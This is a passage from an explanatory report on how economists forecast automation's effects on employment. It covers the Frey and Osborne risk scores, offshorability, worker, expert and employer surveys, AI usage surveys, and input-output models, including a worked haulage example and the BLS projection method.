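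Some of these occupations shrank far more than BLS had projected. The number of computer programmers fell by 41 per cent against a projected 3 per cent, and the number of telemarketers fell by 51 per cent against a projected 11 per cent. BLS analysts attributed most of the fall in telemarketers to do-not-call registries and to caller ID, which lets people ignore unknown numbers. The fall is therefore weak evidence for the 0.99 probability that Frey and Osborne gave the occupation, even though it looks like their best prediction.

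The decline continued. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found that the number of telemarketers fell by another 51 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Their working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago covers 70 occupations, which they took from lists of the jobs best and worst suited to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. They grouped the 70 by Frey and Osborne's probabilities:

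| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment, 2019–24 | Number that shrank | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | 21 | +26% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | 11 | +21% |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | 8 | +22% |

The averages count every occupation equally, however small. The number of fashion and other models rose by 131 per cent, and without them the average change in employment for the high-risk group would be about −6 per cent, the same as for the moderate group. Models' average wage also rose by 124 per cent, which accounts for much of the high-risk group's apparent advantage in pay growth. Without them, the group's pay rose by about 23 per cent, close to the increases in the other two groups.

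Results varied widely within each group. The number of industrial truck and tractor operators, who mostly drive forklifts, rose by 28 per cent even though Frey and Osborne had put their probability of computerisation at 0.93. The number of switchboard operators, scored at 0.96, fell by 47 per cent. In the low-risk group, the number of mathematicians fell by 16 per cent.

The highest scores were somewhat informative. Ten of the 36 high-risk occupations had a probability of 0.95 or more. Eight of these shrank, and the median change across the ten was a fall of about 13 per cent. Half of the other 26 shrank, and their median change was close to zero. Ten occupations are too few to prove much, and a simpler measure would also have picked out several of them, such as telephone operators and new accounts clerks, as routine office work.

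Broady and colleagues report these figures without claiming that automation caused them. The period includes the pandemic, which closed restaurants and increased warehouse work. Their selection also omits most of the large occupations that Frey and Osborne rated high-risk, including cashiers, so the results are a weaker test of the 47 per cent estimate than a full comparison would be.

### What became of the offshorability forecast

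Blinder's forecast concerned foreign workers rather than machines. The Economic Innovation Group's finding that offshorability had no link with job loss comes from a 2019 analysis by Adam Ozimek, who compared Blinder's scores with a decade of census survey data for 414 occupations. The result held whether or not he weighted the occupations by size. Working from home increased most in the occupations Blinder had rated highest, but the change was still small for most of the people concerned, since only about 5 per cent of employed Americans worked at home in 2017.

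Atalay's result is slightly less favourable to the sceptics. An index that averaged Blinder's scores with Jensen and Kletzer's explained 6.5 per cent of the variation, and the more offshorable groups grew more slowly. But patterns are easier to see in broad groups, and many factory jobs score high on the index. Those jobs were losing share for several reasons, so the slower growth is weak evidence that services were moving abroad.

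Counts of American jobs can also hide offshoring. If an American company opens an office in India and keeps its American staff, the number of American jobs does not change, even if the company would otherwise have hired more people at home. Knowing that a job can move abroad is also not enough to predict whether American employment in it will fall. Programming and customer service are both easy to do from a distance. BLS analysts blamed offshoring for most of the decline in American programmers, but the number of American customer service representatives rose by 32 per cent between 2008 and 2018 because demand grew so much, even though offshoring of that work also increased markedly.

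The pandemic revived the question by showing employers how much work people could do from home. In 2023, Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who studies remote work, estimated that about 15 per cent of American service support jobs, such as software development and customer service, could move overseas within a decade (Fortune, 2023). Munyikwa, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *American Companies are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs*, found evidence that this had begun. Using data from the workforce analytics company Revelio Labs, they reported that jobs highly suited to remote work had grown 42 per cent faster outside the United States than inside it since 2019, with no difference for jobs unsuited to remote work. They also found faster growth abroad where the saving on pay was larger. In May 2026, a Fortune headline described overseas call centre employment as still "skyrocketing".

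Blinder's criterion, whether a worker can deliver a service from a distance, seems to predict which jobs companies create abroad, but it did not predict which American occupations would shrink in the first ten years. Jobs can grow faster abroad while still growing at home, and Munyikwa and colleagues' comparison does not show how many Americans lost work as a result. Blinder allowed a decade or two from 2007, so the longer period ends in 2027.

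### Slower growth, mass job losses and the deadline

Most tests of Frey and Osborne's probabilities found that occupations with higher scores grew more slowly than others. The differences were usually modest, and measures of routine work already provided much of the same information. Someone who ranked occupations by the probabilities in 2013 would have predicted their relative growth better than chance.

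Many readers took the scores as a forecast of how many jobs would disappear, and as a forecast they were badly wrong. ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank in Washington, summarised the paper as estimating that technology would probably eliminate 47 per cent of American jobs over 20 years. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, recalled that a local institute soon estimated that about 50 per cent of the country's jobs were vulnerable, and that alarming headlines followed.

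Governments also used these estimates. According to Cedefop, an Irish expert group on skills relied partly on Frey and Osborne in 2018 when it estimated that digital technology would leave the country with 46,000 fewer jobs over five years than growth would otherwise have brought.

Defenders of Frey and Osborne's forecast can reply that its period of a "decade or two" has not ended. Two decades from their 2010 job figures is 2030, and two decades from their 2013 labels is 2033. Coelli and Borland tested only the first five years, and even Broady and colleagues' data stop in 2024.

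The history of older technologies gives this reply some support. Handel found that the occupations with the largest losses between 1999 and 2018 had shrunk mostly because of machines that had been around for decades. The number of word processors and typists fell by 80 per cent and the number of data entry keyers by 66 per cent, long after personal computers arrived in offices in the early 1980s. A check five years after the first personal computers would have missed most of these losses.

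The alarming reading now requires a pace of job loss that is still hard to believe. Employment in the high-risk occupations had risen by 7.4 per cent between 2013 and 2018. For half of the 2013 jobs to disappear by 2033, employment would have to fall by about 5 per cent a year for the 15 years after 2018, or 40 per cent a decade. Handel's figures show that occupations that shrank by at least 30 per cent a decade between 1999 and 2018 held only 7 per cent of American jobs, while Frey and Osborne's high-risk group held nearly half.

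Frey and Osborne estimated only what machines could do, so employment figures for 2033 will not contradict their 47 per cent estimate, just as those for 2018 did not. Their probabilities could still rank occupations in the wrong order, and language models have made that more likely. According to Fortune (2023), Frey and Osborne returned to their paper after ten years and asked whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects.

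Broady and colleagues argue that recent AI has weakened all three barriers to automation that the scores relied on, and has largely removed the barrier for creative work. Frey and Osborne gave writers a 0.04 probability of automation and editors 0.06, but both occupations are now on the list of those best suited to Copilot. Employment changed little between 2019 and 2024, rising 4 per cent for writers and falling 1 per cent for editors. If people in these occupations lose their work before 2033, total job losses may come closer to Frey and Osborne's headline estimate, but the additional losses will have fallen on workers they rated among the safest.

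## Surveys of workers, employers and experts

An exposure score can't distinguish a bookkeeper who spends the day entering invoices from one who spends most of it with clients, so economists have to ask them. They also use surveys to learn things that job descriptions don't contain, such as what people think a new technology can do and whether an employer plans to buy it.

### Workers' accounts of their own tasks

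*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) estimated that 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn accepted Frey and Osborne's probabilities as a guide to what machines could do, but dropped the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work. To do this, they used the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), the OECD's survey of adult skills, in which workers report the tasks they do.

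PIAAC records occupations only in broad groups, so each American respondent could match several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Arntz and colleagues attached all the possible ones to the person and fitted a model of this form:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here y is one of the person's possible probabilities, and each x is something known about the person, such as their education, their pay, or how much selling or teamwork their job involves. Each β measures how much that trait raises or lowers the probability, and ε is the part the traits don't explain. The researchers then gave more weight to the possible probabilities close to the model's prediction, refitted the model, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing. They used the final prediction as each person's probability of automation.

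Arntz and colleagues estimated that only 9 per cent of American workers had an automation probability of 0.7 or above. They attributed the drop from Frey and Osborne's estimate to hard-to-automate tasks within occupations rated as high-risk. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a probability of 0.98, but only 24 per cent of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, scored at 0.92, the share is 4 per cent. These examples are less decisive than they seem, because talking to customers protects a shop assistant only as long as customers need the conversation, and online shops sell without it.

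Using PIAAC also lowered the estimates for other countries. Researchers who matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to foreign job titles had put 59 per cent of German jobs and 35 per cent of Finnish jobs at risk. The PIAAC estimates were 12 and about 7 per cent. Matching titles also misses differences in how countries organise the same job. Austria's at-risk share was 3.2 percentage points above the American share, entirely because Austrians did more automatable tasks than Americans in the same occupations.

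Coelli and Borland argue that most of the fall from 47 to 9 per cent comes from the data, and doubt that variety within occupations explains it. PIAAC has only 39 occupational groups and a fixed list of task questions, too few to separate the risky jobs in a group from the safe ones. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of two kinds of clerk, one scored 0.95 and the other 0.25. If the answers don't distinguish them, the model scores everyone at about 0.6. The share at high risk then falls from half to zero, even if all the clerks of each kind do identical work.

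Their evidence is an unpublished study of Australian jobs, so the size of the effect is hard to judge, but some such effect is unavoidable because a model's predictions vary less than the numbers it was fitted to. The three economists' follow-up, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), reports a fall from 38 to 9 per cent with everything else held constant, so about a quarter of the original gap had some other cause. The 9 per cent is probably lower than Frey and Osborne's probabilities imply, and it still depends on their 70 labels and their cut-off of 0.7.

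### What workers think AI can do

Researchers can also ask workers what a machine could do. The largest recent attempt is *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. The researchers drew 2,861 tasks from the nearly 30,000 in Poland's official classification of occupations and recruited 1,640 employed Poles online. Each person rated 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group, such as managers or clerical workers, on a scale from 0 (no potential for automation) to 100 (full potential). After removing 105 people who mostly answered "don't know", and everyone else's "don't know" answers, the researchers had 52,558 ratings, about 18 for each task.

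Half of the raters had never used generative AI, and another quarter used it only a few times a year. For 91.5 per cent of the tasks, raters did not report doing anything similar in their jobs. Frequent users of AI gave higher ratings, as did people who expected it to transform their field. Gmyrek and colleagues considered giving more weight to raters who seemed better informed but decided against it, partly because they could not tell whether someone who expected a transformation was well informed or just anxious.

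They then asked a panel from the ILO, a Polish research institute and Poland's labour ministry to review 608 of the tasks. They chose people who knew about jobs rather than about building AI, on the ground that technologists tend to overstate what their systems can do at work. The experts usually gave lower ratings than the workers for manual tasks. For clerical and professional tasks they raised some ratings and lowered others. These were among the largest changes:

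| Task | Workers | Experts | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding with various methods and machines | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Running a card game, including shuffling and dealing | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Estimating a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Keeping records of children's classes | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Some of the disagreement over manual work may come from the wording of the question. The instructions asked workers how far "artificial intelligence" could automate each task, although the scale beneath referred to generative AI. A welder who has seen a welding robot could therefore reasonably answer 0.43. The experts also saw the workers' average before giving their own rating. People tend to stay near a number they have just read, so the two groups probably disagreed more than the figures show.

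To settle the differences, Gmyrek and colleagues gave both ratings to two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, and asked each for a final score. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.96, but this is weak evidence that either was right, because both models had seen the same pair of ratings. The researchers also used AI models to adjust the tasks that the experts had not reviewed and to score the ILO's international list of occupations. They concluded that one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. The most exposed group of occupations accounts for 3.3 per cent of all jobs, 4.7 per cent of women's jobs and 2.4 per cent of men's.

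Workers may be better placed to judge their own prospects, since they know their employer. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which American workers on average saw a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If they were right on average, AI would take one job in five in that time. In an Ipsos poll for the American advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, published as *AI at Work* (2026), only 10 per cent of workers earning under $50,000, and 5 per cent of high earners, believed AI would replace their jobs. Both results can be true, because someone who sees a one-in-five chance of losing their job can still expect to keep it.

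### Experts' ratings over twenty years

Most expert opinions about automation concern the future, but O\*NET contains ratings of how automated each job already is. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, gathered 1,505 of these ratings, which they call expert reports, for 832 types of American job between 1999 and 2019. They examined what predicted the ratings and whether scores of vulnerability to future automation, including two published ones, were related to them.

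The two scores did match past automation. Together with pay and employment, they explained about 15 per cent of the variation between jobs. But the 25 most informative O\*NET features explained about 55 per cent, and once Scholl and Hanson included those, the vulnerability scores added little. The strongest single predictor was how far the speed of equipment sets the pace of work, as it does on a production line. The scores' creators were trying to identify jobs open to new technology, but to a large extent they identified jobs that older machines had already reached.

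The average rating did not rise over the two decades, and the same features predicted the ratings at the end as at the beginning. Jobs became more suitable for automation, though, by enough to imply a rise in automation of about a third of a standard deviation. Scholl and Hanson concede in *Automation*, a post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, that the raters' standards may have drifted, so automation could have increased greatly without raising the ratings. For example, a clerk with a word processor in 1999 and a clerk with far more capable software in 2019 might each call the job moderately automated.

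There are also fewer than two ratings per job across the twenty years. According to *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020), this is because each annual release of O\*NET has new ratings from workers for only about a hundred occupations and repeats the old ones for the other eight hundred. In May 2025, Hanson reported in an addition to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* that five more years of data had changed little. Given how slowly the ratings are updated, few of the added ones can have reflected language models.

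Scholl and Hanson also found that increases in automation did not predict changes in a job's pay or employment. Only one of their six results was clear, and it showed employment rising with automation. Their conclusion that workers have little to fear even if an automation revolution comes goes too far. With two ratings per job, much of the measured change in automation is probably noise, which would hide a real effect on pay. And if the data don't cover such a revolution, they can't show how one would affect workers.

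Technology experts have often predicted advances too early. In *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, Handel writes that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1958 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty. But Handel set out to collect failed forecasts, and experts have also predicted advances too late. He notes that the program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go player a decade before people expected it. His list of overoptimistic forecasts includes a 2009 prediction by Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, that AI would reach roughly human level around 2028. That date has not yet arrived, and the forecast looks much less extravagant now.

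People who understand a technology may overestimate its ability to do a job because they don't know the work well. Gmyrek and colleagues give the example of clothing factories, where technologists expected rapid automation and underestimated how hard it is for a machine to stitch fabric that bends. Coelli and Borland compare this to surgeons, who have overrated the effects of their own treatments.

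Handel suggests that a panel like Frey and Osborne's include a devil's advocate to argue against each label. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was not on the panel, complained that Frey and Osborne's results implied that the number of American grounds maintenance workers would fall from a million to 50,000, when no robot was yet doing the work. He was misreading a probability as a share of jobs lost, but his point about the lack of robots was fair, and a devil's advocate could have raised it before the panel settled its labels.

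### Employers' forecasts

Employers decide whether to adopt a technology, so in principle their plans should be the most useful survey answers. The best-known employer surveys are in the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs* series, in which executives, mostly at large companies, say how they expect their workforces to change. In the 2020 edition, the Forum estimated that by 2025 a shift of work to machines would displace 85 million jobs and create 97 million across 26 economies.

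The companies' own answers implied a slight net loss of jobs. The companies expected shrinking occupations to fall from 15.4 to 9 per cent of their staff, a loss of 6.4 points, and growing ones to rise from 7.8 to 13.5 per cent, a gain of 5.7 points. The Forum's projected net gain of 12 million jobs must therefore come from the way it scaled up the answers. That projection is also almost impossible to test, since official statistics do not record whether a machine caused a job to disappear.

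In the World Economic Forum's 2020 survey, companies said that machines did 33 per cent of business tasks and expected the share to reach 47 per cent by 2025. In the 2023 edition, companies put the share at 34 per cent and expected 42 per cent by 2027. More than half the original forecast period had passed, but the reported share had risen by only about one of the expected 14 percentage points. The two surveys did not cover the same set of companies, and generative AI had barely reached companies by the second.

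Employers' answers are hard to correct for bias because their incentives conflict. An executive may forecast a lot of automation to sound modern to investors, but few job cuts to avoid alarming staff. Respondents face no penalty for being wrong. They also usually work in head office and may have little idea how long it takes to change the work in a branch.

### Who actually uses AI

Surveys of present use avoid forecasting. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They identified each person's occupation, then listed its ten most important activities according to O\*NET. Respondents ticked the activities they did, then those for which they regularly used generative AI. The results can therefore be compared directly with exposure scores, which rate the same occupations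 and activities.

Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on which set of scores they used. Their summary of the paper, the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), lists some of the largest misses. The scores implied that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use AI, but 16.8 per cent did. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes probably hold them back. Computer and office machine repairers (75.7 per cent) and special education teachers (70.9 per cent) used it at about twice the predicted rate. Their work is manual or face-to-face, but it also involves planning and looking things up, and they have some freedom to decide how to do it.

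People in the same job also differ in whether they use AI. At least one worker in five used AI in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but more than 70 per cent of workers used it in only 16 per cent of occupations. No task had a usage rate above 70 per cent. Among people doing similar tasks, age, sex and education explained little of the difference in use. Experience with AI mattered more, as people who had used it for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning to use the tools takes a one-off effort, after which people find further uses.

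The time AI saves workers is more concentrated than its use. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 45 per cent of workers used AI for their jobs at least once a month. The 9 per cent who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of the hours saved. Time savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. This is consistent with Bick and colleagues' finding about education, because they compared people doing similar tasks, and better-educated people tend to do different tasks from other workers.

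The most serious gap in these surveys, for predicting lost income, is that they record AI that workers use but miss AI that employers use in place of workers. Only 7.6 per cent of receptionists and information clerks in Bick and colleagues' survey used AI at work. If a clinic installs software that answers the telephone and lets two of its three receptionists go, the remaining one may still truthfully report never using AI. The survey no longer counts the other two as workers unless they have found new jobs.

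## Input-output models and losses at supplier industries

A new technology can reduce the income of people whose own employers never buy it. If haulage firms switch to driverless trucks, the drivers lose their jobs, and the cooks, cleaners and cashiers at the truck stops they used may lose theirs too. A cook would get a low exposure score for driverless trucks because cooking doesn't involve driving. Input-output models can capture losses of this kind. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method, later used it with Faye Duchin to forecast the effects of office automation.

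### From a table of purchases to a number of jobs

An input-output table has one row and one column for each industry, and each column lists that industry's purchases, including those from itself. Dividing a column by the industry's total output gives its recipe, meaning the value of each input it needs to produce one pound's worth of output. Together the recipes form the coefficient matrix, A. Here is an invented economy with two industries:

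| | Bought by haulage, per £1 of its output | Bought by roadside services, per £1 of its output |
|---|---|---|
| From haulage | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| From roadside services | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For every pound of haulage they sell, haulage firms spend 30p on meals, parking and beds for their drivers and 10p on other hauliers. The remaining 60p covers wages, profits and taxes.

Final demand, d, is what households, governments, investors and foreign customers buy, as opposed to what industries buy from one another. Suppose it is £100 million of haulage and £50 million of roadside services. Each industry must produce enough for these customers and for the other industries, so the two outputs, x₁ for haulage and x₂ for roadside services, must satisfy:

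x₁ = 0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 100

x₂ = 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 50

In matrix form this is x = Ax + d, which rearranges to:

x = (I − A)⁻¹d

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the −1 stands for the matrix inverse, the equivalent of dividing. For this economy the inverse has rows (1.2, 0.267) and (0.4, 1.2), so:

x₁ = 1.2 × 100 + 0.267 × 50 = 133.3

x₂ = 0.4 × 100 + 1.2 × 50 = 100

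The 0.4 means that an extra £1 of haulage for final customers requires 40p of roadside services. Haulage firms directly buy 30p of roadside services for each £1 of their output. The other 10p arises because hauliers hire other hauliers, whose drivers also need meals, and because roadside firms buy from one another.

If driverless trucks halve what haulage buys from roadside services, the coefficient of 0.3 falls to 0.15. The rows of the inverse become (1.154, 0.256) and (0.192, 1.154), and output becomes £128.2 million for haulage and £76.9 million for roadside services, a 23 per cent loss for the supplier. Of that loss, £20 million is the direct fall in haulage's purchases at its old level of output. The other £3 million comes from later rounds, as roadside firms buy less from one another and need fewer deliveries.

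The modeller calculates employment by multiplying each industry's output by its labour per unit of output. If roadside services employ ten people per £1 million of output, their employment falls from 1,000 to 769. If haulage employed six people per £1 million and driverless trucks reduce that to three, its employment falls from 800 to 385. Over a third of the 646 lost jobs are in roadside services, which have bought no new machines.

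Cheaper haulage could recover some of this loss by attracting more customers. But haulage now buys half as much from roadside services per pound of output, so its output would have to double to restore their sales. Final demand for haulage would then have to rise from 100 to 220, which would take a demand elasticity of 6 if driverless trucks cut the price by 20 per cent. With an elasticity of 2.5, which was enough to create jobs for the translators in the earlier example, final demand would reach 150 and roadside output would still be 13 per cent below its old level.

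### What the assumptions do to the estimate

The simple model gets its clear answers from strong assumptions, and most of them exaggerate the loss of jobs.

| Assumption | What it leaves out | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipes, unless the modeller changes them by hand | New purchases, such as sensors and remote monitoring for the trucks | Overstates total losses, but understates losses at suppliers that other customers drop too |
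| Fixed prices | Extra sales when haulage becomes cheaper, and pay cuts that save some jobs | Overstates job losses, but misses lost pay among people who keep their jobs |
| No substitution between products, or between workers and machines | Customers who switch from rail to cheaper road freight | Overstates losses in haulage and understates them in rail |
| Displaced workers stay idle | New jobs elsewhere | Overstates lasting losses |

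By contrast, holding final demand fixed makes the model understate losses, because displaced drivers go on spending as if they were still being paid. In reality they would cut back, and shops and cafés far from any main road would lose sales.

The estimate also depends on the coefficient of 0.15 in the example, which is in no official table and is a guess about what driverless haulage firms will buy. If the coefficient fell only to 0.2, roadside services would lose 16 per cent of their output, and if it fell to zero, they would lose 44 per cent. The table shows which industries sell a lot to haulage, but predicting what hauliers will stop buying requires knowledge of the trucks.

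### How BLS uses the method

BLS makes the opposite assumption about displaced workers. It assumes that the economy will be at full employment at the end of the projection period, so anyone who loses a job to a machine has, in effect, found another by then. BLS produces its ten-year projections in six steps:

1. It projects the labour force from population forecasts and from trends in the share of each age, sex and ethnic group that works or looks for work.
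2. It feeds the result into a commercial model of the whole economy, which projects GDP and its main parts.
3. It divides GDP into final demand for detailed products. If a shopper pays $20 for a sweater that the shop has marked up by $10, BLS counts $10 as textiles and $10 as retail trade, so that each industry gets the right share of the output.
4. It uses input-output tables to convert final demand into each industry's output.
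5. It estimates the hours of work each industry needs from its output, its wages relative to its prices, and a time trend that stands for technical change, and then converts hours into jobs.
6. It uses staffing ratios to divide each industry's jobs among occupations.

The formula in the fourth step is a slightly fuller version of the one for haulage:

g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

Here e is final demand for each product and g is each industry's output. B comes from a "use" table and gives the amount of each product an industry needs per dollar of output. D comes from a "make" table and gives each industry's share of each product's total output. BLS needs D because many industries make more than one product. A hotel, for example, sells both rooms and meals. If every industry made only its own product, D would be the identity matrix and the formula would reduce to x = (I − A)⁻¹d.

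Atalay illustrates the last step with airlines. In 2019 flight attendants made up 25.8 per cent of workers in scheduled air transport, and ticket agents 13.9 per cent. If the industry has 500,000 workers and BLS projects 550,000, unchanged ratios would raise the number of flight attendants from 129,000 to 141,900. If analysts expect software to reduce the ticket agents' share to 10.9 per cent, the other shares must rise to keep the total at 100 per cent. Scaling them all up equally takes flight attendants to 26.7 per cent, or about 146,800. The projection would then include nearly 5,000 more flight attendants only because software had replaced ticket agents. BLS staff review the rescaled shares to catch unintended changes like this.

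Analysts change an industry's staffing ratio for one of five reasons. The industry may change what it produces, contract out work, make an occupation more productive, shift an occupation's tasks to a different occupation, or shift them to machines. Only shifting tasks to machines is automation in the strict sense, but a new technology can cause any of the five.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2026) projects that total employment will grow by 3.5 per cent between 2025 and 2035, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million, while office and administrative jobs will fall by 4 per cent, or 752,100. Because the projections assume full employment, the size of the labour force largely determines the total. The projections can therefore show office work shrinking relative to other work, but they cannot show a technology causing mass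 unemployment.

According to the same release, if faster progress in AI raised productivity by the same percentage in every industry, output would be higher but projected employment would not change. If productivity rose more in some industries than in others, the method could in principle show the effect, but BLS has no data on how the gains will differ. It therefore assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress becomes much faster.

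Some expected effects of AI enter the projections through the staffing ratios. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used published exposure scores to choose which occupations its staff should research, and then adjusted the ratios conservatively. This is a sensible use of the scores, because choosing which occupations to investigate doesn't require accurate estimates of how many jobs each will lose. Adjusting the ratios does less to capture losses at suppliers. Lowering the share of drivers in haulage, for example, does not lower haulage's purchases from truck stops in the model. An analyst must also change the input-output coefficients for those purchases, and BLS reviews its projected tables for such changes separately.

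### Supplier losses after Chinese imports

The clearest measurements of supplier losses come from trade. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) compared American manufacturing industries that faced different amounts of new competition from China between 1991 and 2011. They estimated that American manufacturers would have lost 560,000 fewer jobs by 2011 if China's share of the market had stopped growing after 1999, about a tenth of the actual fall from 17.2 million to 11.4 million.

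They then used the American input-output table for 1992 to measure how exposed each industry was through its customers. Iron ore mines, for example, sold 83 per cent of their output to manufacturers, and two-thirds of that went to steel mills. Including all such links, even those to customers' customers, raised the estimated loss to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy, so the direct losses were less than a third of the economy-wide total. The table dates from before the surge in imports, so a forecaster in 1999 who knew which industries China would enter could have used it to list the suppliers at risk.

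Losses at suppliers were large and consistent, but Acemoglu and colleagues found no stable effect on the industries that bought from the manufacturers Chinese competition was displacing. This fits theory, because a firm whose American supplier closes may suffer but can also buy the same parts more cheaply from abroad.

In the places that imports hit hardest, the assumption that displaced workers stay idle was closer to the truth over 12 years than the assumption of full employment. Acemoglu and colleagues also compared local labour markets and looked for growth in industries that did not compete with China, which would suggest that those industries had hired the displaced workers. They found no robust sign of such growth, probably because people who had lost their jobs spent less locally, which reduced demand for other workers. The local comparison put the total loss at 2.4 million jobs.

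### Gains elsewhere after productivity growth

Imports and automation affect suppliers differently. A furniture maker that loses its market to China makes less furniture and buys less wood, while one that automates may make more furniture and buy more wood. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, measured how automation affected suppliers, using data on 28 industries in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007.

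Their measure of technical progress was growth in total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital combined. A boom can raise an industry's measured productivity and its employment together, so for each industry they used the productivity growth of the same industry in other countries. They used input-output tables to link each industry to its suppliers and customers, and estimated how many jobs changed in each place. These are their estimates of the yearly effect on total employment:

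| Where employment changed | Effect per year, in log points (roughly per cent) |
|---|---|
| The industry that became more productive | −0.22 |
| Industries that buy from it | +0.35 |
| Industries that supply it | +0.05 |
| The rest of the economy, through higher incomes and spending | +0.30 |
| Total | +0.48 |

Over the 37 years, the losses in the industries that became more productive added up to about 8 per cent of employment, and gains elsewhere more than made up for them. The effect on supplier industries is so small that it may be zero. Autor and Salomons relate this to a simple model in which an industry that becomes more productive sells more but at a lower price, and the two changes cancel out for its suppliers.

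The gain from higher spending is the least reliable part of the total. Autor and Salomons estimated it by relating each industry's employment to growth in the rest of the economy, whatever caused that growth. A growing workforce raises both output and jobs, so some of the apparent effect of higher incomes may come from population growth. Without the gain from higher spending, the total is still positive, at about 0.18 a year.

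Total factor productivity also covers every kind of improvement, including better management and materials, so the results describe technical progress in general and may not hold for machines that replace people. Autor and Salomons repeated the test using patents and got similar though less precise results, but only for the innovating industry, not for its suppliers and customers.

The small average effect on suppliers could hide large losses that a forecaster needs to identify, because broad industries mix suppliers that gain with suppliers that lose. A maker of truck sensors and a truck stop would both count as suppliers of haulage, and an average near zero could combine a large loss at one with a large gain at the other. Jobs created in customer industries may also go to different people in different places. Labour's share of income fell in the industries that became more productive, and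 gains elsewhere did not restore it.

### A forecast of British output in 2020

The studies of trade and productivity measured effects after they had happened, but the pandemic allowed a test of an input-output forecast published while events were still unfolding. *Forecasting the Propagation of Pandemic Shocks with a Dynamic Input-Output Model* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that follows industries over time as they run down stocks, miss deliveries, and hire or dismiss workers. In May 2020 the researchers forecast that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent lower than in the last quarter of 2019. The actual fall was 22.1 per cent, while the median forecast from other institutions and financial firms was 16.6 per cent.

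They asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could do without for a while, so their recipes were only partly fixed. A steelworks has to stop if it runs out of iron ore, but it can carry on for months without management consultants. A model with strictly fixed recipes would shut the steelworks in both cases.

The result is good evidence that input-output links matter when a shock is sudden, but it applies only partly to new technologies. By May 2020 the lockdown had begun, so the researchers had a fair idea which businesses had closed and which workers could not work from home. Forecasters of automation have to guess which businesses and workers it will affect. Firms also had only weeks to respond to the lockdown, whereas over ten years they can change their suppliers, prices and products, which makes today's input-output table a worse guide. A close match for the whole economy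 can also hide errors in individual industries that cancel out.

### Germany's AI scenario

The most detailed recent application to AI comes from Germany's Institute for Employment Research and its partners. Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, compared two versions of the German economy over 15 years, one following existing trends and one in which AI spreads widely. They used the INFORGE model, which combines input-output tables with equations fitted to past German data. Unlike in the simple model, prices in INFORGE respond to costs, and households and foreign customers respond to prices.

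No past data describe an economy full of AI, so the researchers supplied its effects themselves. They examined 63 industries, judged that AI would matter in 43 of them, and sorted those by speed of adoption:

| Speed of adoption | Industries | Cut in purchases from suppliers | Rise in labour productivity | Extra demand from new products and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 11 | 15% | 20% | 25% |
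| Fast | 12 | 11.3% | 15% | 18.8% |
| Moderate | 13 | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Slow | 7 | 3.8% | 5% | 6.3% |

These are the largest changes allowed by the fifteenth year, and some industries get only one or two of them. The cut in purchases corresponds to halving the 0.3 in the haulage example, but is much smaller. The researchers set its upper limit at 15 per cent, based on published estimates ranging from 9 to 30 per cent. They also added nearly €200 billion of spending on data centres, plus the cost of software and training.

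In the AI scenario, the economy grows 0.8 percentage points a year faster than in the other scenario. After 15 years, about 790,000 jobs that exist in the other scenario are gone, and about 790,000 new ones have appeared. Employment is about 50,000 higher in the first year, nearly 100,000 lower in the fifth, and about the same by the end.

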